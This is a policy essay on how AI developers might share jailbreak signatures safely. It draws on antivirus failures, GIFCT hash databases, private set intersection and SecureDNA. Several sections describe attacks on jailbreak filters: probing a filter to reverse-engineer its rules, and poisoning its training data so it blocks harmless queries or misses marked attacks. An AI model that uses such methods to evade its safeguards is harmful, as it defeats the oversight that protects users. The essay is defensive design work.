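On 21 April 2010 the antivirus firm McAfee released an update that caused its software to flag svchost.exe, a file Windows needs to run, as a virus. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) describes how affected Windows XP computers lost their network connection and restarted repeatedly. Some were missing the file. McAfee's tool for updating all of a company's computers seems to have spread the bad signature faster, and it could not deliver the correction to computers that were no longer on the network. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

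McAfee estimated that the mistake affected less than half a percent of its business accounts, according to InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup*. But one multinational reportedly had 50,000 computers restarting, and a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients except trauma cases.

The signature did so much damage because it matched something that nearly every customer had. Prompts can have common parts too, because companies that build products on Birch's model often put the same instructions before every user's question. If Alder made a signature from a whole captured prompt and left a popular product's instructions in it, Birch might block every user of that product. Birch could at least remove the entry from its own servers within minutes, which McAfee could not do.

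A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024 because of a software bug, not because it mistook something harmless for an attack, though it is sometimes described as a similar case. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the software supplied 20 values for its detection rules to check, while the definition of those rules listed 21. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never had to read the missing value. One of the new rules did check that field, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read a value that did not exist.

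The program CrowdStrike used to check rules before release also assumed there would be 21 values. A pool could have the same problem if Alder wrote entries for a newer version of the format than Birch's filter could read. Birch would have to decide in advance whether a broken filter should block everything or let everything through.

The faulty file is timestamped 04:09 UTC and the corrected file 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). The update spread widely enough in those 78 minutes to crash about 8.5 million computers, according to the estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike was already releasing new versions of its software in stages, starting with its own computers (CrowdStrike, 2024). After the crash, it began releasing detection rules in stages too, and let customers choose when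 to receive them.

### Errors in lists of images and videos

GIFCT's members have found harmless material in its database of terrorist content. GIFCT (2022) reports that one company questioned two hashes that another had added. The hashes represented a music video that was not violent, graphic or explicit, and the company that had added them removed them. Members discovered the mistake only because the database lets them comment on one another's entries.

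Few members comment on hashes in the GIFCT database. By late 2022, members had commented on 34,014 hashes, or 1.6% of the total, and disputed about 6% of those, or roughly 2,000. GIFCT warns against applying the 6% to the whole database because members did not choose the hashes at random. They may comment mostly when something looks wrong, which would make 6% too high. GIFCT (2025) reports that about 2% of hashes had comments at the end of 2024, so nobody had given a second opinion on the other 98%.

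In 2022 GIFCT also asked several members to check random samples of the hashes they had added. They reported no significant quality errors. A few hashes had the wrong label and even fewer did not belong in the database, but GIFCT published no counts. Errors were slightly more common among hashes that other members had commented on, which suggests the comments are useful. In 2024 START, an American terrorism research centre, led a wider review with members and outside experts. GIFCT (2025) promised to carry out START's recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025, but its announcement gave no error rate.

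A wrong entry does the most harm where nobody reviews the material it matches. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* warns that smaller platforms have less capacity to review material that matches a shared signal. It also says that wrongful enforcement more often affects groups such as Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages.

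Human review does not always correct a false positive. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, who had photographed their young sons' genitals because medical staff needed to see an infection. The photos were new, so no hash list could have contained them, but a Google classifier flagged them. Google's reviewers did not recognise them as medical, and the company reported the fathers and closed their accounts. Police cleared both men, but Google did not restore the accounts. If someone had then added the photos' hashes to a shared list, the mistake would have spread to every company that used the list.

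The perceptual hashes of two unrelated pictures can also match, which is called a collision. In 2021 Apple announced that it would use a perceptual hash called NeuralHash to compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with hashes of known child abuse images. Within two weeks outsiders had deliberately made different pictures with the same hash. Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow then searched about 1.4 million ordinary pictures and found two pairs of unrelated photos that collided by accident.

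That is only about two collisions per trillion pairs. But a service that compared a billion photos with a million listed hashes would make a thousand trillion comparisons. At the same rate, it would get about 2,000 accidental matches.

Under a plan it dropped in December 2022, Apple would have ignored an account until about 30 of its photos had matched. It calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year. Such a calculation works only if false matches are independent of one another. Thirty nearly identical pictures from one afternoon could all falsely match for the same reason.

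### Harmless work that looks like misuse

A developer that counted matches per account would have the same difficulty with people who study jailbreaks. A researcher might paste 30 listed prompts in a morning to ask how they work. Journalists quote jailbreaks, and moderators ask chatbots to explain the ones they find. Their prompts match the signature, as does the student's question about the lighthouse paragraph. Birch could reduce these errors by also checking the answer and blocking only if the assistant names the murderer, but it would then have to let the model write at least part of an answer to every matching prompt.

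Biologists and security experts have a harder problem, because they may need the same information an attacker wants. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Companies hire security experts to test their defences by trying to break in, as a criminal would.

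Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin of blocked but probably harmless requests than any earlier model, because it could not reliably tell them from harmful ones. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak one may reach only the low-risk material inside it. Anthropic believes the Amazon jailbreak did this. CNAS argues that defenders often have to overcorrect like this to withstand the newest attacks.

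False positives affect some professions more than others. According to Tech Jack Solutions, early Anthropic data showed that a classifier switched the user to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. That average includes correct blocks and does not show how often the model turned away people in particular professions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and biology-related switches fell by about 85% in its tests. If the new classifier is right about those requests, most of the earlier biology blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot yet rely on the model.

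A safety margin is one company's choice, but a pool could spread it to other companies by accident. If Alder automatically made a signature from everything its classifier blocked, Birch would receive signatures of prompts that Alder blocked only as a precaution, along with those of real attacks, and might start to block debugging questions it had always allowed. Alder should therefore share a prompt only after somebody has confirmed that it produced something harmful. The lists of uses that Anthropic published for Fable 5 would help, because they separate what the company means to block from what it blocks only to be safe.

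Users can also report a mistake only if they notice it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic hid its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models, then apologised and made them visible after AI researchers objected. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### Remedies and their costs

Birch can test a new entry on its own past traffic before using it. If n harmless prompts produce no match, the entry's false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An entry that matches none of a full day's harmless prompts will therefore probably cause no more than about three false alarms a day, whatever the company's size. But a thousand such entries could together cause up to 3,000 false alarms a day, so Birch should also test whole batches.

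This kind of test needs a day's stored prompts, which some customers may not allow Birch to keep. Somebody also has to examine any matches, since a few may be unnoticed attacks. And one day's traffic may contain little from people who write in less common languages, or from scientists who use the assistant once a month.

Birch can cover some of those gaps with a collection of harmless prompts that no entry may match. According to Securelist, Kaspersky tests new detections against collections of clean files, including a critical set, before release, and its products check a list of known clean files whenever they detect something. Birch's collection could include the standard instructions of popular products, biology coursework and articles that quote jailbreaks. Members could build it together but would have to keep adding to it as people found new uses for the models.

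After testing, Birch can introduce entries in stages. A new entry might only record matches at first, on 1% of traffic and then on all of it, before it starts to block. The small first stage matters because an entry that blocks nothing could still crash the filter, as the CrowdStrike update shows. A commenter on Bruneau's post about McAfee said that trying every update on a small group of computers first had worked well. The attack still works on most of Birch's users during the trial, so Birch could shorten the trial to an hour for a critical jailbreak and let it run for several days for an ordinary one.

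Expiry dates would stop old mistakes from piling up. If an entry lapsed after 90 days unless a member confirmed that it had caught a real attack, most wrong or useless entries would disappear without anyone needing to find them. GIFCT, by contrast, generally keeps hashes even after the original material has gone. However, an old jailbreak may come back once its entry has lapsed, so Birch could move expired entries to a slower check on its logs and restore any that matched a real attack again.

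Each entry should also have a confidence label that records who confirmed the attack and how. The label should distinguish members that reproduced the jailbreak from those that only saw a match, or members will repeat the copying that Kaspersky demonstrated. Birch could block matches to entries that two members had confirmed separately and send other matches for review. But reproducing jailbreaks takes skilled people's time, and GIFCT's experience suggests that members will comment on very few entries unless required to.

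Some errors will still get through, so blocked users need a way to appeal. Birch has to record which entry caused each block, or it won't know what to correct. It also has to tell the user that a block happened, which gives attackers useful feedback. AV-Comparatives notes that one customer's report of a false positive can create a lot of engineering work, and a pool would multiply that work if each member investigated the same bad entry separately.

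When Alder withdraws an entry, all members should delete it automatically and look up how they used it. Birch may have locked accounts or passed a user's details to another company because of a match, and deleting the signature doesn't undo either action. If Birch also trained a classifier on the entry, the mistake will remain until Birch retrains the classifier without that entry. Birch therefore needs to keep a list of the entries used to train each classifier, and some withdrawals will require it to train and test a classifier again.

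## Keeping the database from being stolen or poisoned

Full examples are the most useful thing Alder can put in the pool, but they would also be the most useful to a thief, who would get a tested collection of working jailbreaks. Exact hashes would give a thief very little, but they catch only exact copies. Members also need to control what goes into the pool, because one doctored entry could corrupt every member's filters.

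### What a stolen signature reveals

Nobody can run an exact hash backwards, but anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches. For this reason, the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, warns companies not to describe hashed phone numbers as anonymous. Another FTC post gives the example of Social Security numbers. With nine digits, there are at most a billion of them, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes.

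A thief could hash every jailbreak they already had and learn which ones the pool had missed. They could also guess short entries this way, such as a one-line prompt, but not the whole lighthouse paragraph. MinHash entries are less safe than exact hashes because each number comes from a single three-word group. The 128 numbers for a 200-word paragraph would come from about 94 of its 198 groups, so good guesses might recover nearly half of its three-word phrases.

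Embeddings can reveal more. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) recovered 47.4% of short health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts from embeddings made by an OpenAI encoder, with every character correct except for capitals and spaces. In 2023, another team using its best settings recovered 92% of texts of up to about two dozen words from a different encoder's embeddings. Both tests used short texts (60 to 80 characters in the 2026 test), so neither shows how much of a 200-word jailbreak could be recovered. Still, a jailbreak may depend more on its general idea than on its exact words, and a pool should assume that an embedding can reveal that idea.

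Researchers disagree about how much of a picture can be recovered from its perceptual hash. Hawkins, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, rebuilt rough portraits with recognisable hair and face shapes from PhotoDNA and three other kinds of hash. They concluded that companies should protect such hashes almost as carefully as the pictures. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, had some success with faces, but not enough to identify anyone, and failed on a more varied set of pictures. They argue that a program trained only on portraits will produce a plausible portrait from almost anything. That makes the portraits weaker evidence of a leak, but a list of abuse images, like a set of portraits, contains many pictures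 of the same kind.

Madden and colleagues found that randomly flipping a tenth of a hash's bits made the pictures rebuilt from it much worse. But ordinary edits to a picture also change about a tenth of the bits, so companies would need a looser threshold to keep matching edited copies.

### Keyed hashes and hosted lookups

The protection that takes the least computation is a keyed hash, which needs almost no more than an ordinary hash. It mixes a secret key into the calculation, so a thief who steals the list without the key cannot test guesses about what is on it. Birch can do all the matching on its own computers, so nobody else learns what its users type. Keyed hashes can also match lightly edited text if members use the key to choose MinHash's 128 functions.

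However, every member needs the key, so a dishonest employee at any of them could test guesses against the whole list, as could anyone who broke into the least secure member.

The pool could instead keep the list on its own server. Birch would send a fingerprint of each prompt and get back a yes or no. A thief at Birch would find no list, and the pool could limit how many fingerprints each member checks. But the server would receive a fingerprint of everything Birch's users typed, and the operator could guess at a prompt and check whether its fingerprint matched one of them. Birch would also have to wait for each answer.

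Homomorphic encryption can hide a query from the server, which computes on the encrypted query and returns an encrypted answer without being able to read either. Apple uses it for exact lookups, such as checking a web address against a list of adult sites, and for similarity searches, such as identifying the landmark in a photo. To reduce computation, the landmark search covers only one part of the database. The choice of part could reveal something about the photo, so the phone also sends fake queries, and an outside relay hides where queries come from.

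Searching for similar items under encryption is slow. Apple's *Scalable Private Search with Wally* reports eight million queries in 117 minutes. At that rate, a company that receives 2 billion prompts a day would need about 20 days to search for one day's prompts, though more computers would shorten this. *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) lists another system, Panther, that takes 18 seconds and 284 megabytes to search 10 million items. That is too slow for every chatbot reply, but a company could run such a search on the few prompts that a faster filter had already flagged.

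*A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl et al., 2026) compares four schemes for searching embeddings on the same hardware. The lightest was as fast as ordinary search but let the server see which entries were similar. One that encrypted both the list and the query was 4 times slower, and one that also hid which part of the list the query concerned was about 190 times slower. All four assume that whoever searches the list also owns it, so they would protect a pool from the cloud company that stores it but not from the pool's own members.

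### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items on both their lists without showing each other the rest. Companies already use it to find which of a user's contacts have joined a service and to check passwords against stolen ones.

Suppose Alder has recorded jailbreaks about a lighthouse keeper, a postman and a beekeeper, and Birch has recorded ones about a postman and a violinist. An agreed rule turns each jailbreak into a number. Alder raises its numbers to a secret power, here 3, divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder. Birch does the same with its own secret power, 5. They swap the results, and each applies its power to the other's numbers:

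| Jailbreak | Whose list | Number | After the owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lighthouse keeper | Alder | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Postman | Alder | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Beekeeper | Alder | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| Postman | Birch | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Violinist | Birch | 5 | 20 | 19 |

The postman jailbreak becomes 12 on both lists because the order of the powers doesn't matter. Alder sends Birch's numbers back in their original order, so Birch learns that its postman jailbreak is on Alder's list. Birch also sees 16 and 14 but cannot tell what they stand for. Alder learns only how many jailbreaks Birch has. Real systems can use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can find the secret powers by trial and error.

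The six FMF members could measure the overlap between their lists this way without revealing the rest. To block attacks, Birch would compare its incoming prompts, rather than its own list, with Alder's list. Birch could still include guesses among the items it submits, so Alder would have to limit how many items Birch can submit.

When more than two companies take part, the protocol can also require that a minimum number of them hold an entry before it is revealed. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a protocol that reveals an internet address only if a chosen number of participants have it in their logs. An AI pool could use it to publish only jailbreaks that at least two members had recorded, which would keep out many mistakes. But it would also hold back any jailbreak that only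 Alder had recorded, and those are the ones the other members lack.

Matching similar items is much harder than matching identical ones. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is up to 145 times faster than an earlier one. Comparing two lists of 262,144 items, each described by 64 numbers, took between two and just over four minutes and up to 13 gigabytes of data. But for lists like these, the method requires that no two items on the same list have nearly the same value in any of the 64 positions. A list containing several variants of one jailbreak would break that rule. A second version has a looser rule, but the resources it needs roughly double with each extra number, so it could not handle an embedding of 384 numbers.

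Alder and Birch could match lightly edited text by running the exact method on each text's 20 MinHash keys, since an original and a light edit nearly always share at least one key. This would require about 20 times as many comparisons.

### How SecureDNA hides both sides

SecureDNA, the free system for screening DNA orders, has to keep customers' orders private and also hide its list of dangerous sequences. The pieces of DNA it checks are short enough to guess, so ordinary hashes would protect neither. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes how it works:

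1. The DNA company cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to separate key servers.
3. The key servers apply a secret key to the disguised piece and send it back.
4. The company removes its disguise, which leaves a keyed hash, and sends that to the database.
5. The database compares it with the keyed hashes of listed pieces and reports any match.

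The toy example shows why the disguise works. Birch turns the postman's 3 into 13 by raising it to the power 5. The key servers raise 13 to the power 3 and get 12. Birch then undoes its own power and gets 4, the same result the key servers would have got by raising the original 3 to the power 3. Birch now has the keyed hash without having seen the key or shown the key servers the 3.

The database's operator can see how long the order is and which listed pieces it matches, but cannot read the order itself. The DNA company learns whether its order matched. Nobody needs to keep a readable copy of the whole list. Several servers each hold a share of the key, so a thief would have to break into a set number of them before the shares next change.

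SecureDNA finds only exact matches, so its developers add likely variants to the list in advance to catch altered sequences. They also remove any piece that occurs in harmless DNA. In a test on 67 million letters of real orders, they found no random false alarms. The prototype could screen 10 billion letters a year for about $8,000.

A jailbreak pool could use the same design by cutting prompts into overlapping groups of ten words. The lighthouse paragraph has 191 of these groups. Changing "keeper" to "miller" in five well-separated places alters at most 50 of them, so at least 141 still match. Listing variants in advance would help less than it does with DNA, because text is much easier to vary. If 2 billion prompts a day averaged 200 words each, the key servers would have to process about 4.4 million groups a second. One of SecureDNA's small key servers handled 4,400 DNA letters a second,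 so this might take about a thousand of them, a small number compared with the computers that run a large chatbot.

Good cryptography does not guarantee a secure system. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano et al., 2025) found that SecureDNA's servers could not confirm who was querying them, which under some conditions let an attacker get around the query limits. SecureDNA fixed this in version 1.1.0.

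The methods differ in what Birch learns about the list and what others learn about Birch's prompts:

| Method | What Birch learns | What others learn about Birch's prompts | Cost | Similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed hashes stored at Birch | Whether any guess is listed | Nothing | Very low | Light edits, with MinHash |
| Ordinary hosted lookup | The answer to each query | The operator gets every fingerprint | Low | Yes |
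| Encrypted hosted lookup | The answer, sometimes with details of close entries | Little or nothing | High for similar items | Yes |
| Private set intersection | Which of its items match | How many there are | Low for exact matches, high for similar ones | Only with strict limits |
| SecureDNA's design | Which pieces match | The number of pieces and any matches | Moderate | Listed variants and texts with unchanged pieces |

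Keyed hashes are probably the sensible place for most members to start. The more elaborate methods make sense for entries that would be dangerous to reveal.

### Access tiers

None of these methods lets Birch train a classifier on Alder's jailbreaks, because training requires the text. The pool therefore needs rules for which people may see full examples.

A clearinghouse could give every member keyed hashes, give fewer companies the written descriptions, and restrict full examples to named staff who train or test safeguards. The FMF already limits its sharing in a similar way. According to its May 2026 brief, a narrow scope brings together the teams working directly on the risks. A clearinghouse could restrict access further by letting the named staff work with the examples only on its computers.

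SecureDNA shows how a pool might make exceptions. A scientist who needs a listed sequence applies to their institution's biosafety officer, who can approve particular hazards. The scientist then confirms their identity with a physical security key or a one-time code, and the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's lawyers of each order. Similarly, a pool could let a named researcher see the jailbreaks for one subject and record each time they open one.

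Access tiers do not stop an approved person from copying what they see. The pool could put a different harmless, made-up entry in each member's copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to that member. Tiers may also deny full examples to the weakly defended companies that need them most, if the other members do not trust those companies' security.

### Learning the list by probing

An outsider can learn something about the list without stealing it, by sending prompts to Birch's assistant and seeing which ones it blocks. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) found that an attacker with modest resources could closely approximate a filter's rules this way.

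Pooling makes such probing more useful, because an attacker could study the shared list through whichever member monitors its users least, then use the results against the others. But probing mostly lets attackers check whether the prompts they already have still work, and it is a poor way to find jailbreaks they have never seen.

The paper suggests watching for suspicious patterns of queries, giving less informative replies to them, and changing the rules over time. SecureDNA similarly limits queries, looks for unusual patterns of matches, and regularly changes which variants it lists. Sherman and colleagues point out that changing the variants does not hide the original hazards, which stay on the list. The SecureDNA team told them that secrecy mattered less for those, since most known hazards are already described in public documents.

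Vague replies would also make it harder for honest users to appeal. Birch could avoid this by using its most sensitive entries only to search its logs or to trigger a second check, so that a match alone would not change the reply. Some attacks that matched these entries might then succeed before anyone reviewed them.

### Doctored entries

*Rapid Poison* (Huang et al., ICML 2026) showed that an attacker who poisoned 1% of a filter's training data could make it block nearly all harmless queries of a chosen kind or miss up to 96% of attacks that contained a chosen marker. James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song exploited a similar weakness in 2006, using doctored samples to keep a program from learning accurate signatures for computer worms.

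A poisoned signature can do harm without any training, for example if an attacker gets a popular product's standard instructions onto the list. With images, the attacker would need a harmless picture whose hash matched a listed hash. Hawkins and colleagues cite several studies that produced such false matches. Madden and colleagues failed every time they tried to produce one under three conditions: a close match, a small change to the picture and a limited number of tries. A strict threshold therefore gives some protection against false matches, but it also misses more edited copies.

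Private matching can make poisoning harder to notice, because members cannot read the entries they match against. Birch's staff, for example, could not object to an entry before it blocked someone. Critics of Apple's abandoned plan to scan photos feared that a government could force someone to add other pictures to the encrypted list.

### Defences against poisoning

A shared database could accept entries only from vetted companies. This would keep out anonymous submissions, but the companies collect many of their jailbreaks from users, some of whom are attackers. An honest company could therefore pass on a doctored prompt from its logs.

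Each entry should come with a signed record of which company added it, where the text came from and who confirmed it. If an entry is found to be doctored, members can remove everything from the same source and retrain any classifier that used it. But an attacker with several accounts will look like several sources, and detailed records about users create a privacy risk.

Having a second company reproduce each jailbreak would catch entries that don't work, but not the poisoned ones in *Rapid Poison*, which still worked as jailbreaks. *Rapid Poison* also tested a language model as a checker, which missed about 10% of the doctored submissions and wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones. Replacing the model that writes the training variants with one hardened against manipulation worked better in the one case tested, where the share of harmless law questions blocked fell from 98% to zero. The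 paper warns that attackers who adapt to either defence might get past it.

The pool could also limit how much of the training data comes from any one source. A limit for each company would be too loose, because six companies contributing equally would each supply about 17%, and in the experiment 1%, or eighteen doctored jailbreaks, was enough to do serious damage. The limit would have to apply to the original user or finder and be well below 1%. An attacker would then need more accounts, but the pool would also discard good examples from people who find many jailbreaks.

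Finally, members can test each new filter on prompts that no contributor can influence. For a similar purpose in DNA screening, the US standards agency NIST has supplied a monthly test of 1,000 sequences since August 2025, of which 200 are known hazards, 200 are known to be harmless and 600 are ungraded. DNA companies label the sequences and return their answers for scoring. An outside body could do the same for jailbreak filters, with harmless prompts from many subjects, because a filter that wrongly blocks only econometrics questions could pass a general test. Such a test is much less likely to reveal a filter that misses marked attacks, since only the attacker knows the mark.

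## Who controls the database and answers for it

If Alder lists a harmless prompt and the other members block it, somebody needs the power to take it off the list. GIFCT and the organisations that list child abuse images have had to decide who has that power, what belongs on a list, who may read it, what members do about a match and who can complain.

### What belongs on the list

Child abuse images are the easiest case for a shared database. Douek (2020) explains in *The Rise of Content Cartels* that the harm is great, the category is specific, and almost everyone agrees on both points. The law defines the material, and no context makes it acceptable, so a reviewer can usually decide from the picture alone. Mistakes still happen, as in 2008, when the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) listed the cover of *Virgin Killer*, an album by the rock band Scorpions. British internet providers then blocked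 the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in the country could not edit Wikipedia.

Governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so GIFCT at first listed only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, which covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State. That rule was clear, but *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021), a review of GIFCT that it commissioned from the consultancy BSR, found that the rule could discriminate against Muslims and that it missed other kinds of terrorism, such as white supremacist attacks. The review recommended defining the material by what it shows people doing, with narrow thresholds, because a rule about groups can stigmatise whole communities.

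GIFCT has moved in that direction. In 2019 it began accepting attackers' videos of their own violence, and after a review in 2021 it added manifestos and branded propaganda. But its largest behavioural label is still the glorification of terrorist acts, which Douek calls notoriously vague. Journalists and researchers may have good reasons to share the same video that a supporter shares to praise an attack.

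"Dangerous" is in one respect harder to define than "terrorist", because most jailbreaks are legal to write and possess, and the same chemistry answer can help a student or a poisoner. But a reviewer can test a jailbreak by running it, so a pool could list only prompts that got a member's model to give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and leave out prompts that merely look suspicious. Members would still have to agree on what counts as serious help, and they could start from severity scales such as Anthropic's draft.

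### Who may add and remove entries

The IWF and its American counterpart, NCMEC, have their own reviewers, but GIFCT relies mostly on its members' reviewers. Allison-Hope and colleagues wanted GIFCT to require a human check of every new hash, ideally by two people, with a senior employee giving final approval.

In 2021, only the company that added a hash could remove it. GIFCT's 2025 report still describes removal as a choice for members, who may reconsider a hash after another member comments on it. This is a weak safeguard if the company that added the hash is slow, disagrees or has left GIFCT, as X did in 2025. This arrangement also gives a company some power over its competitors. In 2022, the adult site OnlyFans faced allegations that it had used GIFCT to get rivals' content and accounts blocked. OnlyFans and Facebook both called the allegations meritless.

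Allison-Hope and colleagues suggested automatically suspending a hash once enough members had disputed it, until GIFCT could check it. An AI pool could similarly let any two members suspend an entry. Since a mistaken suspension would let a real attack through, members could keep using the entry to search their logs until the dispute was settled.

Governments could not add hashes directly in 2021, and Allison-Hope and colleagues wanted to keep it that way. Under their proposal, a government could recommend material, but a company or GIFCT would review it like any other submission and label it with the government's name. GIFCT would also publish how many recommendations it had received from each government and how many it had accepted.

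### Who may read the list

Only GIFCT and members that have signed its information-sharing agreement can use the database. Civil-society groups have objected to this for years. In a February 2019 letter that Common Dreams (2019) quotes, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the public had "no meaningful information" about how well the database worked. A year later, in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2020), a similar coalition asked the founding companies to accept an independent audit.

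Such an audit is difficult because a list of hashes contains no pictures to inspect. Allison-Hope and colleagues found near-consensus that outsiders should review the database, and collected three proposals. Each company could keep the originals of what it had hashed, GIFCT could keep them all in one place, or reviewers could compare the hashes with a separate collection of known terrorist material. US law lets companies keep most removed content for only 90 days, and a central collection would attract thieves. Comparing hashes with another collection avoids both problems, but a hash without a match could be a mistake or could come from terrorist material that the collection lacks.

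An AI pool would have less legal trouble keeping its originals, since most jailbreaks are text that is legal to possess. Auditors could read a random sample on the pool's own computers. If they checked 300 entries and found none wrong, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. The auditors would need the expertise to reproduce a jailbreak, and the pool would have to trust them with working ones.

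### What happens after a match, and who can complain

GIFCT lets each member decide what to do about a match. The groups that wrote to its founders feared that small companies would remove everything that matched because they could not afford reviewers. Allison-Hope and colleagues heard the opposite from people who knew how small companies worked, though neither side offered figures. These people said many small companies lacked the technology to automate removals, so employees checked matches by hand.

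A shared list can also help a small company avoid removing more than it needs to. Douek describes JustPaste.it, a text-sharing site that one man ran in Poland. Islamic State supporters had begun to use the site, and the man struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. He could have removed all of them, but joining GIFCT gave him a way to find the propaganda and leave the rest.

AI developers would get too many matches for employees to check by hand. A developer's freedom to ignore an entry protects users less when software makes nearly all the decisions.

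GIFCT requires its members to let users appeal, but a user who wins an appeal at one company may still be blocked at the others. Douek argues that centralised censorship needs centralised remedies, so a successful challenge at one company should also correct the shared list. In an AI pool, a successful appeal at Birch would suspend the entry everywhere. A 2013 human rights audit of the IWF, which runs an older list, found that its appeals process and the independence of its inspections were "insufficiently robust".

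### The case against GIFCT and the replies

Douek calls GIFCT a "content cartel", meaning an arrangement in which platforms jointly remove material or people without adequate oversight. She accepts that cooperation can do good, but sees four problems. Users find it harder to learn who made a decision, and one company's mistake spreads to the rest. Companies get credit for cooperating whether or not the cooperation works. When GIFCT announced more than 800 new hashes after the Christchurch attack, for example, nobody outside could check whether some of them matched legitimate news reports. Large companies in effect set rules for small ones. And when every platform removes the same thing, the public may think each one decided independently.

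The civil-society groups worried most about governments, which had seats on GIFCT's advisory committee. They expected officials to press companies to remove lawful speech under the companies' own rules, without going to court. In a second letter in July 2020, sixteen groups said they had chosen not to join the committee. They also warned that automated removal was destroying evidence of war crimes. YouTube had deleted more than 100,000 videos belonging to the Syrian Archive, which documents abuses in Syria, although Douek does not trace those deletions to the shared database.

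In GIFCT's defense, members keep their own policies and need not remove anything. GIFCT also paid for the BSR review and published it. GIFCT's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021) describes the review's 47 recommendations as concrete actions that would help it respect human rights. GIFCT has since adopted a human rights policy, rewritten its criteria and published more figures. In 2021 its four founders held every seat on the board. Now the three remaining founders sit with up to two members elected each year, and Discord and Twitch won those seats for 2026.

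The founders still have a majority, and board members supply the operating budget, though GIFCT introduced compulsory membership dues in 2025. Outsiders advise but have no vote. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, a later review of a child-safety programme, credits GIFCT's outreach and reports with helping to win stakeholders' trust. This assessment is useful because BSR knows the database well, but BSR has also worked for GIFCT and is not neutral.

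Outsiders can now see how many hashes the database contains, how members label them and how many have comments. They cannot tell from those figures which company added which hashes, how many posts each member removed because of a match, or how many of those removals were wrong. Douek objects that counting hashes rewards companies for adding more of them and does nothing to improve accuracy. Allison-Hope and colleagues proposed better measures, including how many hashes are removed after an appeal and what share of users' appeals succeed. The FMF publishes even less about what its members exchange.

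### Antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a jailbreak's fingerprint has little to do with prices or customers, so the antitrust risk is probably low. The risk would rise if members agreed that all of them must refuse the same lawful requests, or if they kept a rival out of the pool to weaken it. Letting each member decide what to do about a match therefore reduces antitrust risk as well as free speech concerns. The FMF's May 2026 brief describes a legal structure meant to keep exchanges between FMF members within the law.

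How far antitrust law limits joint decisions about content is unsettled. TechFreedom's *The First Amendment’s Boundary Between Expression and Commerce* introduces nine essays with a range of views on the question.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked experts whether AI companies need a formal antitrust exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Neither the lawsuit nor the experts' answers concern signature sharing, but a cautious company lawyer may still see the lawsuit as a reason to limit contact with competitors.

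### The 2015 information-sharing act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) legally protects companies that share information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* lists protection from antitrust claims and other liability, limits on how regulators may use the information, and limits on its release under freedom of information law.

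Companies cannot be sure how long this protection will last. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) reports that the law expired on 30 September 2025, was restored on 12 November and lapsed again for several days after 30 January 2026. In February, Congress renewed it retroactively until the end of September. A stopgap then extended it to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

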